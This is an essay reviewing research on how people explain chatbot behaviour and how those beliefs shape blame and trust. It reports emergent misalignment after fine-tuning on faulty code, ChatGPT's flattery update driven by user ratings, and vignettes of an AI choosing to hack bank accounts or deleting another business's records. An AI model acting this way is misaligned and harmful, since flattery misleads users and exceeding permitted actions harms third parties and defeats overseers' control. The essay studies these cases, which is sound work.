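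Emergent misalignment was much harder to foresee. Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual ones "highly surprising", according to The Decoder. If specialists were surprised, an ordinary developer in 2024 could hardly have foreseen it. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on bad advice today can't say that nobody knew this could happen.

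Researchers are also learning to predict where misalignment will appear. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how close each of 822 questions lay to the training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to draw more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 would mean that the closer of any two questions always drew the more evil answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal state before narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

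Prediction is harder than that figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, and for each combination they reported the model layer that gave the best result. Their method also ranks questions by risk but does not show in advance whether a new set of examples will do any harm.

Whether someone could have foreseen a behaviour, in the everyday sense and whatever the law may require, depends on who they were, what others had already found out and how much detail they needed. Often the practical way to foresee a behaviour is to test for it. Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot falsely promises refunds in 3% of conversations about returns. If the shop holds 100 such conversations with it before opening, it has about a 95% chance of seeing the promise at least once. One person could do this in an afternoon without a theory of training.

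### "Just autocomplete"

People commonly shorten the training account to the claim that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", like the phone feature that suggests the next word. They often say this to correct someone who thinks a chatbot has a mind, and they regard it as the sober technical truth. Lin lists it as a misconception because it treats one true fact about language models as the whole explanation.

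Models predict text, and people who remember this will be less impressed by a chatbot's apology or a court case it has invented. This fact is also compatible with the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, because writing as a villain would is still a way of continuing text.

But describing ChatGPT as a predictor of text leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. ChatGPT predicted the next piece of text before the April update, during it and after OpenAI withdrew it, so that description cannot explain why only the updated version was so flattering. Explaining that requires knowing about the rewards used in the later training.

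It also leaves out the rest of the product, including the tools. Lin notes that once a chatbot can use tools and receives the results, predicting text has become a way of choosing actions. If a chatbot with access to the lamp shop's payment system writes "issue refund", the money will leave the account.

The way people work with a model also affects the results. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 were hardly better at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Calling the model "just autocomplete" does not explain why the results of the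 two trials differed, because the description applies equally to both.

Describing a chatbot as only autocomplete makes a customer who believed its promise seem foolish and at fault. It overlooks the responsibility of the company that put the chatbot behind a button marked "Ask us anything". Lin adds that people who dismiss these systems as parrots tend to underestimate the risks of using unreliable ones on a large scale.

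### Does "grown" let companies off?

Critics can bring a similar charge against the phrase "grown, not built". Nobody is to blame for the shape of a tree, so a company that says its model was grown seems to be excusing itself in advance. The company can still take the credit and the subscription fees when the model does something clever, and blame the way it grew when it does something awful. On this view, "we do not understand our own models" sounds modest but serves as a disclaimer, particularly if the company could have learned more by testing for longer.

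Company statements give the critics some material. In its first statement about the flattery, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "skewed towards" overly supportive responses, as though the model had drifted there by itself. But in the previous sentence OpenAI acknowledged its own role, writing that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

The reply to the charge is that growing something is still an activity that people can do badly. A cheesemaker does not design the bacteria that ripen a cheese, and may know little about their chemistry, but chooses the culture and the temperature, checks the batch and decides when to sell it. If customers fall ill because nobody checked, the cheesemaker cannot excuse it by saying that the bacteria grew on their own.

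AI companies make comparable choices about data, rewards, tests and release dates. OpenAI made all of these choices for its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. It used newer data, gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had no test for flattery, and released the update on a Thursday despite its testers' doubts. It was also able to reverse the update in about a day.

Amodei begins the essay by insisting that people can still change which applications they build and how they release them, so he is not offering the "grown" metaphor as an excuse. But his list of what a developer controls consists of the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm. It omits tests and release dates, which were among the decisions that mattered most in the GPT-4o case. "Grown" fairly describes what happens inside the weights, but it leaves out most of the work done inside the company.

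Choosing the training conditions does not give a company control over everything that follows. Betley's team had no reason to expect that training a model on faulty code would lead it to praise Hitler. But they were running an experiment, and nobody had to rely on the result. A company that cannot predict how a model will behave can still decide how many people will use it on the first day. It has a weaker case for giving an update to hundreds of millions of people in two days when its models are harder to predict.

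A shop that rents its chatbot cannot alter the rewards, but it chooses the documents, the prompt and the launch date. Users also have some influence, since everyone who gave a thumbs-up to an agreeable reply contributed very slightly to the flattery. But each user was judging a single reply, and only OpenAI could see the totals, decide how much they should count and withdraw the update.

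## Whether these beliefs change who gets blamed

When ChatGPT began to flatter its users, people could blame OpenAI, the users who had rewarded agreeable replies, or ChatGPT itself. Each folk theory of chatbots suggests a different party to blame, but people with different theories may still blame the same one.

Most of the research concerns the mind theory. In 2020, when Stanford Medical Center allocated scarce COVID-19 vaccine doses, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received one, while some administrators and remote workers were included. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the result to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting residents chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, uses the incident to warn that people in charge can deflect blame onto a machine, and that this will be easier if the public thinks the machine has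 a mind, because a machine with intentions seems a proper target for blame. Blaming a machine also carries little risk, since nobody has to worry about accusing an innocent person.

The opposing view is that people can blame a machine and its makers at the same time. A customer who thinks a shop's chatbot lied may be angrier with the shop for using a chatbot that lies to customers.

It is also possible that blame depends little on whether people think a system has a mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities. On average, they rated the AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and they thought ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Yet they held a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

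### From harm to blame

In 2014 the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed the path model of blame, in which people assign blame by answering a series of questions. They first ask whether a person or company caused the harm. If not, they assign no blame. If so, they ask whether the harm was deliberate. For deliberate harm, the amount of blame depends on the reasons behind it, because a good reason can excuse a harmful act. For accidental harm, the amount of blame depends on whether the person or company should have prevented the harm and whether they could have.

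Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the model into a ranking and tested it on 199 Americans acting as jurors in invented cases about AI. A party that did not cause the harm ranks at 0, and one that caused it deliberately ranks at 4. A party that caused it by accident ranks in between: at 1 if it had neither the duty nor the ability to prevent the harm, at 2 if it had only one of these, and at 3 if it had both. Among parties that had caused harm by accident, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if each juror's numbers had been shuffled at random among the parties. The model was much worse at predicting equal blame. Parties with the same profile received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance. The model can therefore help predict who gets more blame, but not how much more.

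People's folk theories could change how they rank the lamp shop's blame for its false promise. Someone who holds the hidden-controller theory would rank the shop at 4, for deliberate harm. Someone who holds the lookup-and-rules theory would rank it at 3, because an employee should have removed the old page and could easily have done so. For someone who holds the training theory, the rank depends on whether a careful shop would have tested its chatbot.

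People who hold the mind theory judge the chatbot itself on the path for deliberate harm. This need not reduce the shop's blame, since the model does not fix the total amount of blame. But a customer who thinks the chatbot made up its own mind might also conclude that the shop could not have stopped it, which would lower the shop's rank. This is the most plausible way for belief in a chatbot's mind to reduce the shop's blame.

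### Blame that has to add up to 100%

Joo tested the effect of perceived mind in three studies in early 2022, before ChatGPT was available. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents. In one story, the AI in a photo service labelled a user's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the AI could plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

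For each extra point of perceived mind, the AI's share of the responsibility rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. The shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. Ratings of the AI's feelings predicted its share better than ratings of its planning and awareness (4.1 points against 1.0 for each point on the scale). This is surprising if blame depends mainly on planning and self-control, as Colombatto suggested. Perhaps people who think a photo service has emotions are also ready to treat it as a person in other ways.

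A correlation can't show whether the belief or the blame came first. People who already blamed the AI might have said that it acted intentionally to make the blame seem fair. So in the second study, Joo tried to change how much mind people saw in the AI. Some participants read about an unnamed program that decided the order of vaccinations at a university. Others read that the AI was named Tay and was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog, and loved *Star Wars*. This description raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, and raised ratings of its fault by about two thirds of a point on another seven-point scale.

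This time the 163 participants rated each party's fault separately, and those who read the human-like description did not blame the company less. They blamed the programmers, company and government slightly more, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed a violent video to a three-year-old. They were also told what the company, the programmer and the team managing the AI had each done, and they again divided 100% of the blame among the parties. When the AI was described as a "fun-loving guy" called Tony who could make intentional decisions, it received a larger share and the company a smaller one. Both differences were only just significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant on the more common two-tailed test.

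Much of the difference between the studies probably arises because Joo asked people to divide blame between the parties. Suppose the lamp customer gives the shop 70% of the blame and the chatbot 30%, then raises the chatbot's share to 40% after hearing something that makes it seem more like a person. The shop's share must drop to 60%, even if the customer is just as angry with the shop as before. If the customer rated each on a separate scale, the shop's score could stay the same.

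In both studies, the company's share of the blame fell, though arithmetically it could have been another human party's. Joo suggests that a company is easier to excuse because its role is vaguer than a programmer's. But the company always received more blame than the AI, including when the AI had a name and hobbies.

### An AI that chose to rob a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI decided rather than its personality. In their first study, 50 people in Britain and the United States read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own that hacking into bank accounts is the best way to do this, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Participants scored the AI and Brown separately for blame, giving the AI an average of 78 out of 100 and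 Brown 45. The AI also scored higher for causing the losses (80 against 42) and for being able to foresee them (68 against 38).

Four further studies changed the story. The average blame scores for most versions were as follows:

| What happened | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money; the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
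| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The AI asks Brown for money; Brown decides to hack | 94 | 26 | Not in the story |
| The AI orders Brown to hack | 87 | 57 | Not in the story |
| Brown asks for money; the AI decides to hack; the developer had tested it too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown orders the hacking; the developer had ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |

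Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. When Brown ordered the hacking, they blamed him most, although the AI still carried it out. But they blamed an AI that also chose its own goal no more than one that chose only the method. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply blame a machine more as it becomes more independent.

Even people who blame an AI heavily seem to judge a human more harshly for the same choice. They gave Brown a score of 94 when he decided to hack after a vague request, and gave the AI 74 when the roles were reversed.

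The versions with a developer are the most relevant to whether companies escape blame. In one of them, experts said that proper security tests could have anticipated the failure, but the developer had not done enough of them. Participants gave the developer a blame rating of 82, higher than the rating for the AI that had robbed the bank. This fits the path model, because participants had read that the developer could and should have prevented the harm, while readers of a news report often don't know either of these things.

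Carro and Lagnado conclude that bringing in a developer reduces the blame on the user but not on the AI. The evidence that it reduces the user's blame is much weaker than the evidence for the developer's high score. Brown's score was 36 with a developer in the story and 50 without one, but this compares separate groups of people from two studies, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The AI's score was also lower with a developer, by about 5 points, and the effect of adding one did not differ significantly between Brown and the AI. When Brown had ordered the crime, adding a developer left his blame almost unchanged.

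The last study described the AI's machinery in more detail. A language model turned Brown's innocent request into a plan, and a separate tool with access to the necessary resources carried it out. Brown's blame score was 28, compared with 50 in the simpler version, while the language model scored 70 and the tool 79. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the parts. Participants did not have to divide a fixed total, so blame for one party can affect blame for another even when each is rated on a separate scale. A more technical explanation can apparently reduce the blame on the human user, but the story had no developer, so the results do not show whether a company would also be blamed less.

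### Changing only the words

Critics of the way people write about AI often object to verbs such as "think" and "decide", which they say encourage readers to see a mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words affect people's opinions, including those about responsibility. Their final sample was 815 Americans with no background in computer science.

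Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible for the harm in six short stories. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed.

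In every group, each party's average rank changed by at most about a tenth of a place. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence of no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on the ranking of any of the three parties. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

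The researchers gave a fifth group articles about catastrophic risks from AI to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the evidence again favoured no change in how they ranked users and developers. The check therefore shows that reading can change some opinions about AI, but not that it can change opinions about responsibility.

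The ranking was also too coarse to catch every change in blame. With three places and no ties, someone could blame the AI much more than before without changing the order. It is unclear how to classify the restaurant, since it both uses the chatbot and offers it to the public. Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether the human-like wording had made readers attribute more of a mind to the AI. Their result gives good reason to doubt that a few verbs in an article will free a company from blame. But it doesn't show that a firm belief in a chatbot's mind would have no effect, and describing an AI as owning a dog and loving *Star Wars* suggests a mind much more strongly than saying it "thinks".

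### Where the machine's fault goes

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so jurors who think it was at fault can only hold someone else responsible, or no one. Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiment to find out whom, if anyone, they blame instead.

Each juror considered two of four invented cases. In one, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The AI company trains the system on the file, other users extract long passages and post them online, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. In another, a restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

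The jurors first learned a simple legal test of fault. Under this test, a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

Among the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The jurors seem to have paid attention to what the AI had done. Nearly 40% of the verdicts in the manuscript and website cases, where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm, gave it some fault, compared with 16% and 10% in the two cases where it had not clearly contributed.

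How much mind the jurors saw in AI had little relation to how much they blamed it. At the end, they rated the capacities of the AI systems they used in daily life. The share of fault they gave the AI in the case had a correlation of 0.12 with the agency they saw in those everyday systems and 0.11 with the experience they saw in them, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both figures are compatible with no relationship. Joo's first study found correlations above 0.36, but its participants rated the AI in the story, whereas these jurors rated other systems. Two thirds of the jurors also answered zero to both questions about feelings, which left little variation in those ratings and made any correlation harder to detect.

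After the first round, the researchers told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the three remaining parties. The researchers call it blame leakage when the AI's share of the fault moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Measuring it requires deciding where the fault should have gone.

Three jurors gave identical first answers in the manuscript case: 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who had used the AI, and 15% to the AI. The absolute reference adds the AI's whole 15% to the deployer's share, on the assumption that the deployer should be held responsible for its AI. The proportional reference scales the other three shares up to total 100% while keeping their ratio the same, so the author's share becomes 10 ÷ 0.85, or 11.8%.

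| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute reference | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional reference | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| One juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

One of the three jurors matched the absolute reference exactly. Another answered 12, 47 and 41, which is the proportional reference in whole numbers. The third gave the answer in the last row. In that answer, 25 points leaked by the absolute measure, 15 to the author and 10 to the editor, and about 17 leaked by the proportional measure, most of them to the author. The deployer's share fell from 40% to 30%, even though the AI's share had to be reassigned. If the law deducts the victim's share from the damages, the change would cost the author $15,000 of the $100,000 loss.

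Of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) leaked by the absolute measure. By the proportional measure, 26 of 95 (27%) leaked. The proportional measure can't be calculated for the other two because they had given the AI all the fault.

The gap between 73% and 27% comes mostly from jurors like the second one. They kept everyone else's relative blame about the same when the AI was removed, which is little evidence of bias against the victim. The higher figure includes them because they did not assign all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Whether they should have done so is a moral and legal question beyond the scope of the experiment. The lower figure includes only verdicts that moved extra blame towards the victim or user, so it is better evidence that removing the AI changed what jurors thought of the others. Those 26 verdicts were about 7% of all verdicts in the analysis.

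Even the lower figure may be slightly too high. Every juror learned that the AI could not be at fault, so no comparison group divided the fault a second time without that information, and some jurors may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered. Leakage was also far from universal. One juror gave the AI's entire share to its maker, writing that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

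### Whose creation it is

That juror's reasoning resembles a common intuition about property. *Children hold owners responsible when property causes harm* (2018) reports that children aged three to seven think owners should apologise for harm caused by their belongings, even when the children don't believe the owner allowed it.

Harm can also affect whether people think something has an owner at all. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2026) reports seven experiments with 2,499 Americans. Most of the stories were versions of *Frankenstein*. A biologist called Eliza builds a living creature, Krugon, from human body parts. While she is away, Krugon leaves the laboratory and either drowns a dog or saves one from drowning. Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon when it had drowned the dog, and they thought she deserved blame.

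The researchers considered whether people said Eliza owned the creature Krugon only because they had no other way to blame her. In the third experiment, participants could agree that Eliza deserved blame but did not own Krugon, yet they agreed most strongly that she owned it and deserved blame. In the last experiment, a circus captured Krugon and made money from it. When Krugon had been helpful, participants were more willing to say that Eliza should receive some of the profits or get it back, but less inclined to call it hers. People therefore seem to call someone the owner of a harmful creature partly to mark who is responsible for it.

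In several of the stories, Krugon had mental abilities like those of an average human, and participants still blamed its maker, Eliza. This offers some reassurance that a machine's mind won't shield its maker from blame. But the experiments never compared a thinking creature with a mindless one that did the same damage, so they can't show whether Krugon's mind reduced the blame Eliza received.

The Krugon results may also not apply to chatbots. In a supplementary experiment with robots, harm did not increase judgements of ownership, and a second one gave mixed results. One explanation is that people already assume that someone owns a robot, which leaves little room for harm to strengthen the belief. The same could be true of ChatGPT, since most people already believe that it belongs to OpenAI. The creator's intentions also mattered. When Eliza had hoped for a peaceful creature, participants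 were just as likely to call it hers whether it killed the dog or saved it.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The experiments measured blame in different ways. When participants scored each party separately, they still blamed the makers. Human-like details left the company's fault score about the same in Joo's second study, and a negligent developer received more blame than the AI that had robbed the bank. Making the AI more human-like reduced the company's share of the blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and then by a few percentage points.

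That loss is more than an accident of the questionnaire, because some real decisions have the same form. An angry customer can blame the lamp shop, the developer and the chatbot as much as they like, but a jury that divides fault has only 100% to assign. The fear that AI will serve as a scapegoat is most convincing in such cases. Even there, the evidence that seeing a mind in AI causes the shift is thin, with only one correlational study and one small experiment with borderline results.

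An AI's actions appear to affect how much people blame it more than their beliefs about what it is like. Blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74 out of 100 when it chose the crime itself instead of following Brown's order. Giving an AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised the fault people assigned to it by about 11% of the length of the scale. The comparison is rough because the stories and scales differed, but the jurors also blamed the AI mainly when it had done something. People blamed the makers most when the story spelled out what they had neglected. A company may therefore avoid more blame by keeping its test results private than by giving its chatbot a personality.

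None of these experiments first asked participants where they thought the AI's behaviour came from and then compared whom they blamed. Ratings of how much of a mind the AI has are no substitute, because they bear on only one of the theories. They cover that theory only partly, since a person can believe that a chatbot has intentions and also that the company put them there.

The closest evidence is in the comments that Nguyen and colleagues collected from jurors who blamed the AI. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the business records "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately, which was not directly involved in the deletion. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer" allowed it. The researchers contrast jurors who treat an AI as partly independent of its deployer with those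 who treat it as dependent. One would expect jurors who see the AI as dependent to assign its fault to the deployer, and jurors who see it as partly independent to leave more of the fault with the AI, but the researchers illustrate the contrast with quotations and do not test it.

It would be difficult to test whether these beliefs change blame. Telling one group that the lamp shop's promise came from an old web page, and another that it came from training, would change the facts of the case as well as people's beliefs. The first group might reasonably blame the shop more, because it could easily have deleted the page. Researchers would need to leave the cause unknown, as it usually is for a customer with a screenshot, and change only what people believe about chatbots in general, perhaps with a lesson beforehand. They would also have to check that the lesson had worked, because the quiz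 results from PatchLens suggest that it might not.

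## Whether these beliefs change how far people trust chatbots

The lamp customer had to believe the chatbot and buy the lamp before they had anything to complain about. What a customer thinks the chatbot's answers are based on could affect that decision too. Someone who thinks it reads from the shop's returns policy has a reason to believe it, while someone who thinks the owner uses it to lure buyers has a reason to check.

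### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is how far people say in a survey that they trust a chatbot. Reliance is acting on its answers. The two often go together. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered test questions with help from the language model Llama 3.1. Among people who rated their trust below 5, the rate of under-reliance (rejecting good advice) was 65.1%. Among those who rated it above 8, the rate of over-reliance (accepting bad advice) was 56.4%.

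A person can tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and still follow a chatbot's advice because checking it would take ten minutes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output.

Well-placed, or "calibrated", trust means relying on a chatbot when it is right and not when it is wrong. Users seldom know in advance which it will be, so they have to consider how often it is right on that kind of question and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot answers 97 out of 100 questions about returns correctly. A customer who believes every answer will be misled three times, while one who believes none will ignore 97 correct answers. A customer could sensibly take the chatbot's word when buying a light bulb but check the returns page before buying an expensive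 lamp.

Relying too little on chatbots is also a problem. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz questions, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts. They made this mistake more often than they followed an incorrect suggestion.

### The same chatbot with three motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether beliefs about a chatbot's motives affect stated trust. In the study, 310 people talked for about half an hour to a chatbot that offered mental health support. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that the chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about their wellbeing, and the rest that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half talked to a chatbot that used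 GPT-3, an early large language model, and the others to a version of ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the chatbot was trustworthy. The averages were as follows:

| Chatbot | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| ELIZA | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

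The description changed GPT-3's average rating by as much as 1.3 points. It made no detectable difference for ELIZA, which participants found repetitive and nonsensical whatever they had heard about it. So a belief about motives can affect trust in a chatbot that performs reasonably well, but it doesn't seem to raise trust in one that performs badly.

Not everyone believed what the researchers told them about the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring believed this, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative.

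MIT News also describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot cared wrote more positively and got more positive replies, while suspicious people wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. The paper's data support the negative half of this loop much better. When people thought GPT-3 was manipulative, the tone of both sides fell during the conversation on both of the researchers' measures. When they thought it was caring, only the chatbot's tone rose, and only one measure showed this clearly. Still, some participants may have had better conversations than others with the same chatbot, which could explain part of the difference in ratings.

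The experiment measured only what people said. Participants did not have to act on the chatbot's advice, and the researchers did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad. The experiment also needs repeating with a current model, since the contrast between GPT-3 and ELIZA suggests that the effect depends on how capable the chatbot is.

### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Chen and colleagues, reports two experiments that together cover stated trust and reliance. In November 2024, 470 Americans without specialised knowledge of AI watched one of three short videos or none. All three videos explained that language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and described how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for,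 and the third presented them as companions with their own intentions.

Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for thinking (5.00, against 4.47 for everyone else) and emotions (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

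People who had watched the companion video reported the least trust in the models' answers, 4.31 out of 7, and those who had watched the tool video reported the most, 4.77. The other two groups fell in between. This counts against the idea that seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people trust it, because the companion video should then have raised trust too. People may see a chatbot as a friend without expecting it to be a reliable source of facts.

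In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. They excluded anyone who used chatbots more than twice a week. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, reading a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of its replies contradicted themselves, including some that gave the right answer. One reply, for example, said that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that tour companies offered dives. The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta if their answer matched Theta's.

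The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but none of the videos detectably changed overall reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. The group that watched the tool video, which had produced the highest stated trust in the earlier experiment, relied on Theta slightly less than the other groups, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

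The quality of the reply mattered much more. People agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory replies, but still accepted 87% of the consistent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of chatbots as machines may keep people alert.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants' trust was well placed. Theta's contradictory replies were right as often as its consistent ones, so participants got about 45% of the questions right with either kind, less than the 50% they would have averaged by tossing a coin. They had no way of knowing how unreliable Theta was, and in ordinary life a contradiction is probably a useful warning. But watching for contradictions would not have helped the lamp shop's customer, because the promise of a refund didn't contain one.

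A further analysis used people's beliefs, instead of the videos, to predict agreement with Theta. For each extra point participants gave language models for thinking, the odds of agreeing with Theta were about 18% higher. Ratings for emotions did not predict agreement. This fits the division between agency and experience, since a source's knowledge matters much more than its feelings to someone looking for a fact. But the link is only a correlation, and half the participants gave their ratings after using Theta, so its answers could have affected how much thinking they attributed to language models.

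### Whether people who know less are keener

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of people predicted the opposite. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

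Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about how AI works are keener to use it because it seems more magical to them. Someone who sees a program write a love poem may be awed that a machine seems to understand love, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. As this explanation predicts, the researchers' last study found that people who knew more were keener to use AI for tasks that did not seem to require human qualities.

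The studies tested people's knowledge of AI with quizzes, mostly of 17 or 25 questions, and measured "receptivity" as willingness to use AI, reported past use, or a preference for AI over a person. They did not measure whether people who know less about AI trust it too much. In one study, 234 students said how they would use ChatGPT for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Ten more correct answers on the quiz went with a score about half a point lower. But a student who planned to have ChatGPT write the assignment and then check the facts themselves could score 4, so a high score did not necessarily mean blind trust.

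The findings also count against the idea that less knowledgeable people think AI is better than it is. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower quiz scores thought AI was less capable and feared it more, yet were more interested in using it.

Even the link between knowledge and use is uncertain for chatbots, because the result depends on which traits the analysis adjusts for. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study of past use, which had asked 401 people about five kinds of AI product and averaged their answers. Less knowledgeable people were clearly more likely to have tried image generators, website builders, productivity tools and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, knowledge made no significant difference after adjusting for age, income and several other traits, but the relationship was significant with the original study's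 adjustments.

### Do people trust looked-up answers too much?

Critics of the lookup-and-rules theory often assume that it makes people gullible. This is plausible, because someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a store of facts would expect the answers to be as reliable as the store, and would expect a precise detail, such as a case name, to come from a record. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* argues more broadly that people who cannot recognise a chatbot's likely errors have to fall back on trust.

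Some evidence, such as the Copilot users who stopped investigating once they saw a citation, suggests that these beliefs affect trust, but it comes from a few people, with no comparison group. The 45% of Americans who chose "database" in Searchlight's poll did not judge any answers, and Chen and colleagues watched people judge answers without asking where they thought the answers came from. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask people where they think a chatbot's answers come from and watch the same people judge them.

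Chen and colleagues' videos all explained that language models learn from data, and one also described how the models generate text. People who had watched the videos agreed with Theta no less often than people who had not. This is indirect evidence that believing chatbots use a database is not a major cause of over-reliance, but nobody checked whether the videos had changed that belief.

People can also give a chatbot's advice a lot of weight for reasons that have little to do with where it came from. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave its advice more weight than their own first estimates. They gave it still more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation suggested the advice might be poor. Like Theta's readers, they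 seem to have judged the answer mainly by how it was written.

Whether people trust a chatbot too much when they believe it looks up its answers also depends on the chatbot. A customer who trusts the lamp shop's chatbot for this reason is largely right if it does search the returns page and the page is current. Someone who asks a chatbot with no search tool for a court case would be badly wrong to trust the answer for the same reason.

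### What teaching changes

If false beliefs cause misplaced trust, teaching people how language models work should reduce that trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that such teaching makes people more discerning, not simply more trusting. It cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin with machine-learning models that were not chatbots, in which people who had received lessons relied on the models when they performed well and were more cautious when they did not.

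The closest test with a chatbot was less successful. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. Those who had read it did ignore correct suggestions more often. The text seems to have made them warier of ChatGPT without helping them tell which suggestions were wrong.

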